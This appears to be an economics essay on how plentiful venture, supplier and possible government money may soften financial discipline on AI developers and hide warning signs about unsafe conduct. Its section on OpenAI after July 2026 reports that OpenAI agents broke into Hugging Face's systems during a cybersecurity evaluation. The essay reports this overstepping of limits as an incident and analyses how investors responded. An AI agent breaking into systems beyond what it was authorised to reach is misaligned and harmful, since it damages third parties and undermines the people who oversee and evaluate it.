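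Familiarity also makes it harder for investors to stop funding a failing company. *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* followed 1,060 venture investments in 684 European technology companies. Domestic investors tended strongly to put more money into failing companies, which the study relates to emotional, social and institutional differences between them and foreign investors.

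When no new investor wants to join, the existing ones sometimes fund a round themselves. Ewens, Rhodes-Kropf and Strebulaev (*Insider Financing and Venture Capital Returns*, 2016) found that these inside rounds led to more failures, fewer stock market listings and lower returns. Some of the companies were surely weaker to begin with, which is why outsiders stayed away, but the low returns suggest that insiders paid too much to continue.

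Survival rates are harder to interpret. *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms* (Puri and Zarutskie, 2012) uses 25 years of data to compare venture-backed firms with similar firms that had no venture money. Fewer of the venture-backed firms failed, and most of the difference arose in the first years after funding. The venture-backed firms grew larger but were no more profitable when they were sold, listed or closed. Investors may have kept weak firms alive in those early years, or they may have picked better firms and helped them.

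All of this research concerns commercial failure. It makes it plausible that surplus money leads investors to stop funding failing companies late, but it doesn't measure whether the companies they kept alive were careless with other people's safety.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

A company that sells chips or computing to a startup has an extra reason to keep it in business. Suppose the investor in the earlier example makes chips, and the startup would spend $50 million of the second round on chips that cost $20 million to produce. Funding that round would earn the investor an immediate profit of $30 million as well as the $130 million next year. It would therefore fund the round if its required return were below 62.5%, compared with about 18% for an ordinary investor.

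That calculation assumes the chips would otherwise go unsold. If another customer is waiting for them, the supplier makes the same profit without rescuing anyone. Suppliers therefore have the strongest reason to rescue customers when demand for chips weakens, which is also when other investors are likely to leave.

The largest AI companies now commonly receive investment from their suppliers. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In November 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. These investments were not rescues, and a company can have good reasons to invest in a fast-growing customer. But instalments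 that depend on how much equipment a customer installs are a weak form of staged financing, because the customer can receive them without showing that the equipment earns money or is used safely.

Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, comes closer to Kornai's definition. CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that, through April 2032, Nvidia, one of its shareholders, must buy any capacity covered by the agreement that CoreWeave can't sell to others. The initial order was worth $6.3 billion. Because CoreWeave knows in advance that it will receive this support if its sales fall short, it can build more capacity than it otherwise would. The support has limits, and it protects CoreWeave against weak demand but not against claims for harm.

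Suppliers can also spread soft budget constraints through an industry. Maskin and Xu describe a theory by Perotti about firms in formerly socialist countries that sold on credit to customers who couldn't pay. Once enough firms depended on one another in this way, even those that could have reformed preferred to wait for a collective bailout. AI suppliers have far stronger finances than those firms had, but a supplier with large stakes in its customers has more to lose if several of them fail together.

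### The dispute over a government backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal guarantee, which she called a "backstop", could make it cheaper to borrow for AI infrastructure. After a public outcry she said that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had made her point unclear. Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

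The previous month OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres and to offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers in the supply chain. A tax credit that a company receives whether or not it succeeds is an ordinary subsidy. A loan guarantee is closer to a soft budget constraint because the government pays only if the borrower can't. The guarantee also gives the lender less reason to check what the borrower is doing.

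The commitment problem also applies to Sacks's promise. A government may sincerely refuse to bail anyone out and still change its mind in a crisis. Sacks's argument about competition makes the promise more believable and has some support in theory. Maskin and Xu review a model by Segal in which a monopolist deliberately stays inefficient because the government can't do without its product and will pay to keep it running. With many producers, each can expect only a small chance of a subsidy and does better by becoming profitable.

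Competition protects the government much less if the companies fail together. Maskin and Xu also discuss Mitchell's "too many to fail" problem, in which a government that would let one failing bank close rescues all of them when many fail at once, because closing them would do too much damage. AI developers share suppliers, investors and lenders, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt several at once. The US government has also shown that it will put money into technology companies it considers important, taking a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. AI developers therefore have some reason to expect help in an industry-wide crisis, but much less if they get into trouble alone.

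### Whether a rescue covers unsafe conduct

A serious objection to the second premise is that investors who would rescue a company with weak sales may refuse to rescue one that has hurt people. A founder who expects help with weak sales but not after hurting people has no less reason to be careful.

In the refinancing example, though, the investor treats a legal settlement like any other cost. At a required return of 10%, continuing is worthwhile as long as the final payoff exceeds $121 million, so the investor would accept up to $9 million in settlements due at that time. At 5%, the limit rises to $14.5 million. Cheap capital therefore covers only a little of the cost of unsafe conduct in a company that is already failing. A successful company can expect investors to cover much more. If it would still be worth $50 billion after paying a $5 billion settlement, investors have good reason to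 supply the $5 billion even when capital is scarce.

New investors who rescue a company may demand a large share of it, which reduces what its founders and earlier backers own, so these people still bear part of the loss. The new investors may also replace the managers. Guriev notes that when governments rescued banks and companies after 2008, chief executives were fired and shareholders were wiped out. Managers who expect that treatment have reason to avoid needing a rescue, even if they are sure that the company will survive. But a buyer can also look after founders and investors while leaving the company behind, as Google did when it paid Character.AI for its technology and hired its founders.

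A government might pay for harm that no investor would cover. In an interview published in November 2025, Altman said he expected the government to become the insurer of last resort for AI. He later explained that he meant catastrophes such as a large AI-assisted cyberattack, not the rescue of a company, and that he didn't want the government to write insurance policies for AI firms. A government can compensate victims and still let the responsible developer go bankrupt. But if it also spares the developer from paying, the developer has less reason to prevent harm, much as in Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

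Expecting a rescue can also change how fast firms grow. In Guriev's model of state-owned firms, those that expect a bailout are willing to pay more for staff and capital, which raises costs for private rivals. The state-owned firms that survive are larger and more profitable than the surviving private ones, although they are worse run on average. AI developers also compete for scarce staff and computing power, so one that is sure of its next funding round could outbid a better-run rival. This would favour careless developers only if investors were more willing to rescue them than careful ones, for example because the careless developers had launched sooner and had more users to lose.

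## Which ventures investors back when money is plentiful

Besides keeping old ventures alive, abundant capital may change which new ones get funded. In a boom, investors may fund riskier companies, which fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. The popular explanation is instead that investors run out of good companies and fund bad ones. More startups fail under either explanation, but neither by itself means that more people get hurt.

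### Worse companies or riskier ones

Bad companies and risky ones both fail often, but the value of those that succeed can distinguish them. Successful companies funded in hot markets should be worth more than those funded in quiet markets if investors are backing riskier companies, and less if they are backing worse ones.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 US startups that raised their first seed or Series A round between 1985 and 2004 until the end of 2010. They measured market activity by counting the other startups that raised a first round in the same quarter. Startups first funded in a busy quarter, at the 75th percentile of activity, had a 35% chance of failing, compared with 20% for those funded in a quiet quarter, at the 25th percentile. Yet the busy-quarter startups that later listed on the stock market were worth $54 million more on the day they listed, after adjusting for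 industry, year of listing, the level of the stock market and other factors.

The table gives the unadjusted averages, with quarters split at the median level of activity. The last three rows cover only startups that listed.

| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
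| Patents from the first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The successful startups from busy quarters also had more patents and more citations, which suggests that they were more innovative as well as more highly priced. The pattern doesn't depend entirely on the internet bubble. When startups that began in 1998–2000 were excluded, the link between busy quarters and failure was less than half as strong but still clear, and the link between busy quarters and value at listing hardly changed.

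The startups from busy quarters were not necessarily better investments on average. Adding the adjusted difference of $54 million to the $200 million value from quiet quarters gives $254 million for busy ones. A 10% chance of $254 million in busy quarters is worth about $25 million, compared with $26 million for a 13% chance of $200 million in quiet quarters. This rough check ignores startups that other companies bought, but it suggests that hot markets mainly widen the spread of results.

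Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's deals in busy and quiet quarters and found that the same investors had more failures in busy ones. The extra failures in a boom therefore don't come only from inexperienced investors who arrive during it. Investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years also had larger successes in busy quarters. Less experienced investors had more failures but no detectable gain in the size of their successes, so the popular view of booms may be about right for them.

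The effects were larger still when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used buyout fundraising to isolate changes in the supply of money. Abundant capital therefore seems to change what investors do, apart from any change in the opportunities available. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that investors and founders may also manage companies more aggressively in hot markets, and the study can't separate that from a shift towards funding more novel companies. The difference matters for safety because a novel technology may be harmless, but a company in a hurry is more likely to skip tests.

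### How financing risk affects new ideas

In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) use "financing risk" to mean the danger that a healthy startup can't raise its next round. In their model, investors are rational and together have enough money for every worthwhile project, but each must predict whether others will invest later.

The figures behind one of the paper's charts, read here as millions of dollars, illustrate this. A startup needs $100 million a year. Each year it has a 50% chance of attracting a buyer, a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of needing another $100 million. A buyer will pay $300 million if the startup could raise more money instead of selling, but only $100 million if it couldn't. Investors require a 10% return.

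In a boom, investors see an 80% chance that money will still be available next year. The possible sale is then worth $118.2 million today, so the startup's value after the first year's cost, V, is

V = 118.2 − 100 + (0.3 × 0.8 / 1.1)V

The last term is the chance that the startup continues and finds new money. Solving the equation gives about $23 million, so investors fund the startup. In a slump, they see only a 20% chance of funding next year. The possible sale is worth $63.6 million and the project loses about $35 million on average, so they refuse to fund it, although the technology is the same.

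Investors could protect the startup by providing two years' money at once. In the boom case, that would add about $16 million to its value, mostly by strengthening its position with a buyer. But in the model, a founder whose project has failed spends whatever money is left. With a 20% chance of failure in the first year, the expected loss on the second $100 million is about $18 million, which is more than the benefit. If the chance of failure were 10% and the chance of needing more money 40%, two years' funding would be worthwhile.

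The least proven ideas depend most on investors' confidence that money will be available later. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant, which investors can fund in full at the start, with a new kind of biofuel refinery, which needs pilot plants first. Their earlier data fit their model. In hot markets, investors backed younger startups and shared each deal with fewer co-investors, as they might if they worried less about future funding.

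The model describes small experiments that investors can stop, so it poorly fits a $65 billion round for one AI developer. Janeway and colleagues discuss research by Bernstein and co-authors in which growth in late-stage funding since 2014 was associated with fewer startups receiving early funding. If a few large investors put their money into bigger rounds instead of more rounds, early investors have reason to crowd into the same few startups. The current boom has both giant rounds and a record number of first rounds, so it could be funding more experiments while giving a few companies a large advantage over the rest.

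### A wider spread of returns and more harm to others

A wider spread of returns increases investors' risk but doesn't necessarily endanger anyone else. However, a single decision can increase both risks. Suppose a company can either test its medical chatbot thoroughly or launch it immediately. Thorough testing gives the company a 10% chance of being worth $500 million. Launching immediately gives it a 6% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of harm to outsiders. Both plans cost the same, and in all other cases the company is worth nothing.

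| | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to investors | $50 million | $60 million |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $0 | $40 million |
| Expected value to society | $50 million | $20 million |

Investors gain $10 million on average by choosing the fast plan, and society loses $30 million. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the fast plan would be worth only $20 million to investors, and they would choose the careful one. Limited liability prevents this, because shareholders can't lose more than they put in.

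The effect of liability also depends on whether the harm happens when the company fails or when it succeeds. Liability does least to restrain companies that harm people only in cases where they fail anyway, because victims then have nothing to claim and the fast plan is still worth $60 million to investors. If the harm happens only when the company has succeeded, victims can take the whole $1 billion. Investors then keep a valuable company in 4% of cases instead of 6%, so the fast plan is worth $40 million to them and they prefer the careful one.

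Investors who hold many startups care little that the fast plan fails more often. A fund with 100 careful companies can expect ten successes worth $5 billion in total. A fund with 100 fast ones can expect six successes worth $6 billion, along with two accidents that cost outsiders $4 billion.

A founder has only one company and may prefer a safer strategy. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argue that venture investors use their contracts and influence to overcome this caution, because one or two huge successes produce most of a fund's gains. Preferred stock, for example, entitles investors to get their money back before founders receive anything. Suppose an investor has paid $100 million for half of a company that the founder could sell today for $110 million. The founder would get $55 million with ordinary shares but only $10 million with preferred stock, so a 25%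 chance of owning half of a $1 billion company looks far more attractive.

Broughman and Wansley also describe an unwritten bargain. Founders pursue risky strategies, and in return investors let them sell some shares early, keep them in their jobs if the company struggles, and soften the consequences for them if it fails. Customers and others outside the bargain bear some of the risk without compensation. This is a theory of how investors behave, and it does not establish how often the strategies they favour endanger people.

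The numerical example also assumes that carelessness is more profitable than care. If testing raised the careful plan's chance of success from 10% to just over 12%, investors would prefer that plan too. The conflict doesn't require abundant capital, since investors with little money would also choose $60 million over $50 million. A low required return can even help the careful plan, because delay then reduces the present value of its returns by less. Abundant capital makes the problem worse if it leads investors to fund more fast plans or supervise them less.

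### Less oversight when investors compete

Before investing, venture firms normally do due diligence, checking a startup's finances, technology and customers. Afterwards, they have traditionally taken board seats and pushed to replace founders who couldn't manage a larger company. When many investors want the same deal, a founder can choose one who asks fewer questions and accepts less control. Janeway and colleagues cite anecdotal accounts of venture firms competing in booms by promising to interfere less.

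Contracts provide firmer evidence. *Venture Capital Contract Design* (Williams, 2018) examined more than 5,500 US venture financings from 2004 to 2015. It found that the supply of venture capital was related to other contract terms as well as price, which fits the idea that plentiful money strengthens founders' bargaining position. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ewens and Malenko, who found that investors controlled 60% of startup boards after the second funding round in 2003, but only 25% in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute the change to plentiful private capital and the falling cost of starting a company.

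Broughman and Wansley doubt that competition among investors fully explains founders' control. If supervision makes a company more valuable, founders should accept it at the right price even in a boom. In their theory, founders receive control partly in return for taking risks, so founders might keep much of that control even after money became scarce.

Optimism can also weaken due diligence when there is no pressure from rivals. Suppose a check costs $200,000 and would save a $10 million investment if the founder is lying. The check is worth doing only if the chance of a lie is above 2%. An investor who believes that 5% of founders lie will pay for it, but during a boom, an investor who believes that only 1% lie will skip it. Dyck and colleagues draw on Povel, Singh and Winton (2007) and Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) to make a similar argument, that optimistic beliefs raise the expected reward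 for fraud while giving investors less reason to look for it.

### Whether booms produce more fraud

Dyck and colleagues used government enforcement actions, private lawsuits and news reports to collect 614 cases of alleged fraud at venture-backed US startups founded since 2000. Not all of these are proven frauds, and courts dismissed some of the claims, often for procedural reasons. The figures here come from the first version of the paper. A revised version covers 654 startups and reaches similar conclusions.

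One test of the effect of hot markets used the prices investors were paying for early-stage companies in the same industry and year as each startup's first venture round. When these prices were one standard deviation higher, startups were 27% more likely to face a fraud case later. When the estimate used only the variation in prices linked to buyout fundraising, the increase was 139%. Since about 0.9% of startups in the sample had a fraud case, these increases imply rates of roughly 1.2% and 2.2%. Both estimates support the idea that hot markets lead to more fraud, but the gap between them leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

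Founder control may be part of the reason. In a separate analysis, Dyck and colleagues followed 78,852 startups year by year, 519 of which had fraud cases, to see what preceded the fraud. Startups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to begin a fraud than those where investors held or shared control. The link also appeared when they compared the same company at different times, so fixed differences between founders can't fully explain it. This doesn't prove that founder control causes fraud, because a founder who plans to deceive investors may first seek control of the board.

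Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4% higher chance of fraud. When ownership is divided among many investors, each has less reason to pay for supervision and may leave it to the others. So although having several investors may make it easier to stop a bad project by refusing to provide more money, as in the theory described earlier, it may also make them worse at noticing lies.

Fraud was also more common in startups that had raised a larger share of their money on terms that let investors recover more than they had put in before founders received anything. Such terms leave founders with little unless the company does extremely well. Investors can demand them more easily when money is scarce, so scarcity may also encourage fraud.

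The main weakness of this research is that it misses undetected fraud. Large, prominent companies are sued more often, perhaps partly because they are watched more closely. Dyck and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by examining companies that had just listed, all of which face close scrutiny. Among these, venture-backed companies were 54% more likely than similar companies without venture backing to face a fraud lawsuit over events that began within two years of listing. The gap came mainly from the years 2013 to 2023, when founder control was more common.

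After a fraud case became public, the founders involved went on to start about as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders with no such case. If investors don't avoid founders accused of deceiving investors, they may be even less likely to avoid founders who harmed only outsiders, though the study didn't test this.

### Who the victims were

Most of these frauds harmed investors. In cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, the victims included investors in 89% of cases and the general public in 6.5%. The public was a victim in 22% of criminal cases brought by the Department of Justice. Both agencies choose which cases to pursue, and the SEC exists largely to protect investors, so neither percentage for the public measures how often startups in general harm it.

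Fraud is also a poor measure of carelessness. A developer that openly releases an untested model may hurt people without lying to anyone, so it wouldn't appear in the data. Dyck and colleagues left out misconduct, such as bribery and labour violations, that involved no allegation of fraud. Their results show that booms can weaken supervision enough for some founders to deceive investors. The same investors would plausibly also miss careless treatment of users, but that is an inference.

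The blood-testing company Theranos shows how deception can harm both investors and patients. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, raised money with false claims about the technology while patients relied on the results. Theranos later had to void or correct nearly 1 million tests, according to *Taming Unicorns*, Matthew Wansley's CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of his legal research on large private companies. Wansley argues that misconduct at some of these companies went undetected for years. The number of these "unicorns", which fall outside the disclosure rules for listed companies, grew from 39 in 2013 to more than 600 by 2021. That growth increases the possible scale of harm, but it doesn't show that unicorns behave worse than listed companies of the same size.

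### Valuable experiments and missing data on harm

Defenders of venture capital reply that light supervision and frequent failure are part of how it produces new technology. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026) opposes broad new liability for venture investors partly on this ground. Opponents of stricter rules for private companies often cite Moderna, which spent years as a private company before it developed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines. Tighter regulation might have slowed it down.

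Janeway and colleagues describe research by Howell and co-authors, which found that venture-backed companies produce an unusually large share of the most-cited US patents, and that this share rises in booms and falls in downturns. Some of these inventions may make people safer. For example, a startup with an unproven method for finding dangerous faults in AI systems might get funding only in a hot market.

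But patents and stock market values don't measure harm to outsiders, which is what the disagreement is about. Lower standards and more experiments can also occur together, as Janeway and colleagues point out. Investors' tolerance for failure is much easier to defend when an experiment takes place in a laboratory and mostly risks their money than when a company releases an untested medical chatbot and puts its users at risk.

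To settle the question, researchers would need records of injuries, security breaches, product recalls and similar harms for startups that began in hot and quiet markets. They would need to include companies that later failed, since liability restrains those least, and to count harm both per user and in total. They would also need to adjust for prominent companies attracting more complaints. They could then use buyout fundraising to test whether extra money caused extra harm, as they have done for failure and fraud. Records of how long each company tested its products before release would help show whether haste was the reason.

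Such a study could detect common harms, but rare ones would be hard to detect. Suppose 1% of startups from quiet markets seriously harm outsiders and 2% of those from hot markets do. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 startups from each kind of market to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 from each, almost four times as many in total as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf had. To study the risk of disasters that no startup has yet caused, researchers would have to look for warning signs such as skipping tests and ignoring safety staff.

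## Bubbles and the loss of market feedback

The third premise is that surplus money hides warning signs. Managers learn about their own conduct partly through market feedback, the changes in price, revenue, funding terms or insurance costs that result from how a company behaves. If investors' money moves those figures for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct, managers and backers may miss problems they would otherwise have noticed. The extreme case is a bubble, when assets trade above the value of the income investors can reasonably expect from them.

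### How a share price carries bad news

Suppose a listed company worth $50 billion sells a medical chatbot, and outside researchers publish evidence that the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Investors expect lawsuits and lost contracts to cost the company $2 billion. Some shareholders sell, and people who own no shares can sell short by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. The selling stops when the company is worth about $48 billion.

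That 4% fall hurts managers because their own shares lose value and new shares will raise less money. This happens even if no trader cares about patients. But the fall reflects only what the company itself would have to pay. If the advice did $2 billion of harm and patients could recover only $200 million, the price would fall by 0.4%, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day.

### Why prices rise too far, or seem to

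Edward Miller's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) argues that when investors disagree, optimists set the price, because pessimists who can't sell short can only stay away. For example, suppose 100 investors' valuations of a share are spread evenly between $50 and $150, and there are only 20 shares, one for each buyer. The 20 most optimistic investors buy at about $130, although the average valuation is $100. If a safety fault worries only the other 80, the price stays at about $130.

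Confusing news can even raise the price. If an incident lowers the average opinion to $95 but widens the range of opinions to between $25 and $165, the 20 most optimistic investors will now pay about $137. In Miller's theory, safety news lowers the price only if it changes the minds of people who already like the company.

In Scheinkman and Xiong's *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), investors also pay for the chance to resell. They trust their own information too much, so they disagree, and their disagreements shift over time. Suppose two investors both think a share is worth $100, and each has an independent, even chance of revising that to $120 or $80 next year. Whoever owns the share can sell it if the other comes to value it more. The higher of the two valuations will be $120 three times in four and $80 otherwise, for an average of $110. Ignoring interest, a buyer would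 therefore pay $110 today for a share that nobody thinks is worth more than $100. Such a buyer has more reason to ask whether the next buyer will worry about safety than whether the product is safe. Early venture investors are in a similar position because they depend on others to fund later rounds.

Abreu and Brunnermeier, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), explain why well-informed investors may not end a bubble. These investors notice the bubble at different times, none can burst it alone, and none knows how many others have noticed. Suppose an overpriced share gains 2% a month while the bubble lasts and will lose 30% when it bursts. An investor who is certain the share is overpriced still does better on average by holding it for another month if the chance of a crash in that month is below 6.25%. New money makes an early crash less likely, so it encourages investors to keep holding.

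These investors may know that a company tests carelessly and still own its shares. The theory also allows a small incident to cause a large fall in the share price, because a public event can prompt everyone to sell at the same time. The size of the fall would then be a poor measure of how serious the incident was.

High prices don't always reflect a mistake, however. Janeway and colleagues describe a model by Pástor and Veronesi (2009) in which investors learn rationally about a new technology. At first people try it on a small scale, and its risks affect only the few companies involved. If it proves productive, the whole economy adopts it, and investors can no longer avoid its risks by diversifying, so they demand a higher return. For example, a company expected to earn $5 a share every year forever is worth $62.50 a share at a required return of 8%. Good news that raises expected earnings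 to $8 lifts the price to $100, and a later rise in the required return to 12% cuts it to about $67. The price rises and falls as it would in a bubble, even though it was reasonable throughout.

If Pástor and Veronesi are right about AI, high valuations do not show that investors are ignoring bad news, and the third premise is much weaker. But their theory does little to help distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because a fall in prices caused by risks common to the whole technology affects both. Such a fall might also look like punishment for whatever incident came just before it.

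The theories are hard to tell apart while prices are still high. Janeway and colleagues cite a study by Goldfarb and Kirsch of 58 technologies over 150 years, only some of which produced bubbles. The study links bubbles to uncertainty about a technology's commercial promise, a persuasive shared story, and investment by ordinary savers. Before 2026, few ordinary savers could buy shares directly in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A stock market listing lets short sellers bet against a company, but it also lets in ordinary savers, whom Goldfarb and Kirsch associate with bubbles.

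### Prices of private companies

Miller's theory fits private companies especially well, because investors normally can't sell these companies' shares short. A single enthusiastic investor can set the share price in a funding round, and that price then stands until the next round, perhaps for years, even if the company hurts someone in the meantime.

Published valuations also leave out part of what investors believe. Gornall and Strebulaev's *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020) estimates that the valuations of 135 unicorns were nearly 50% too high on average, and more than 100% too high for 14 of them. A published valuation is calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest ones, which usually come with protections that the others lack.

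These protections can prevent bad news from affecting the valuation. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a startup, with the right to get that money back before anyone else. The published valuation is $1 billion. The startup is equally likely to end up worth $1 billion or $400 million, an average of $700 million, and the investor gets $100 million in both cases. Then someone discovers a safety fault that would reduce the worse outcome to $200 million. The startup's average worth drops to $600 million, but an investor with the same protection would still get $100 million in both cases and so would pay the same price, leaving the published valuation at $1 billion.

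In Gornall and Strebulaev's earlier working paper, 32% of the unicorns put recent investors ahead of all others, 24% gave them a veto over a stock market listing at a lower price, and 14% guaranteed them a return in a listing. Common shares, the kind employees usually hold, had none of these protections and were overvalued by 58%. Investors negotiating a round see its terms, so a careless company may still face tougher conditions, but its staff and customers see only the headline valuation.

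Large companies can now stay private for longer. According to Janeway and colleagues, Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020) argue that deregulation, particularly a 1996 law that made it easier to sell private shares across the United States, helps explain the growth in late-stage private capital. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, also point to the JOBS Act of 2012, which let large private firms avoid public reporting. They want to reverse those changes and have companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events promptly.

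Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and co-author of that paper, had already made the wider complaint in *AI Has an Uber Problem* (2024). He argues that plentiful private money delays market discipline until a company lists its shares or even later. Founders and employees can sell some of their shares without public scrutiny, and startups compete for the richest backers before they compete for customers. His example is Sidecar, which pioneered using satellite positioning to match passengers with drivers but lost out to Uber and Lyft because it couldn't raise enough money.

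O'Reilly writes about competition rather than safety, and he approves of heavy spending on research and factories, as at Tesla and SpaceX. His argument applies to careless practices only where public investors would have noticed them and expected them to cost the company money.

### Prices held below cost

Investment can also distort the feedback a company gets from its customers. O'Reilly says Uber and Lyft used investors' money to subsidise fares, then raised them sharply once they had driven out the competition. While fares were subsidised, neither company could easily tell how many passengers preferred its service and how many just liked cheap rides.

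A subsidised price can hide dissatisfaction with safety in the same way. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $30 a month to provide, and a customer who valued it at $40 reads about its faults and then values it at only $20. The customer would cancel at a price of $30 but stays at $10, with investors covering the other $20, and the company's growth figures look as good as before. A more careful rival that spends $32 a month on each customer can't win this customer over without a subsidy of its own.

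How far this describes AI in 2026 depends on the company. O'Reilly suspected in 2024, partly because of reports about Anthropic's margins, that the leading developers might satisfy their investors only by crushing all competition. But Anthropic made an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so its customers as a group paid more than it cost to serve them. In the same quarter, OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). That loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells subscriptions below cost, because the company also spends heavily on developing new models.

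### Event studies of AI incidents

Researchers can measure how investors react to bad news with an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return that the wider market would have led them to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1% on the day of an incident, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share instead falls 2%, the abnormal return is −3.2%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative effect.

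*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average cumulative loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at five US financial companies, while their industry lost only 0.13% over three days. If that gap held generally, listed companies would bear nearly all the cost of their own incidents, as selection against carelessness requires. But the average is very weak evidence about a typical incident, because one company that lost 85% and four that lost 5% would give almost the same figure.

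*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jiang and co-authors found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have lowered the price when they read the warning, in which case the feedback came earlier. Or they may have grown used to warnings that every company prints.

Share prices may also fall for reasons unrelated to harm. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in one day in February 2023 after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong. The mistake injured nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. A company might respond to such a loss by testing its advertisements more carefully, or it might hurry to catch up with its rivals.

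None of this evidence compares booms with quiet periods, so it can't test the third premise, that plentiful money makes investors react less to an incident.

### OpenAI after July 2026

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and full records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

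The incident did not seem to deter OpenAI's investors for long. In March, the company had raised money at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. By the start of October, it was seeking up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). After some investors resisted, OpenAI lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion before new money, which was still 47% above the March figure (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). On November 6, investors reportedly paid in the first $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more to follow (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

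Lower reported revenue is a likelier explanation for the $150 billion cut than the break-in. OpenAI first asked for $1.4 trillion when reports put its annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. In October the reported figure fell to $50 billion, because the higher one had counted sales through partners in full (as Axios explained that month in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Investors therefore paid 25 times reported revenue instead of 20 times. They might have paid still more without the break-in, but there is no similar company without an incident for comparison.

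At first, customers didn't leave in numbers large enough to show in the totals. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's revenue at the end of September was 77% higher than a year earlier, and that sales to businesses had more than doubled. But most of that year came before the break-in, and growth had picked up after OpenAI launched a new model in June. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The totals don't show whether OpenAI lost sales because of the break-in. The break-in may even have impressed some buyers, since it showed how capable the agents were. On November 5, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work.

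The legal risk has grown since investors agreed on the price. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Shares in a listed company would have moved within minutes, but OpenAI's published valuation dates from at least ten days before the suit and won't change until investors negotiate a new one. OpenAI has also postponed its listing to 2027. In September, Sam Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", but these reports don't connect the delay to the break-in.

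This case only partly fits the third premise, because surplus money didn't conceal the warning from investors, who could read about the break-in for months before they paid. They apparently judged that it would cost OpenAI little compared with what they hoped to gain. Counting only the first demand, they were right, since $100 million is less than 0.01% of $1.25 trillion. Surplus money may have made that judgement easier.

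### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 tested how public investors respond to explicit warnings. The risk section of its prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The prospectus warns that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

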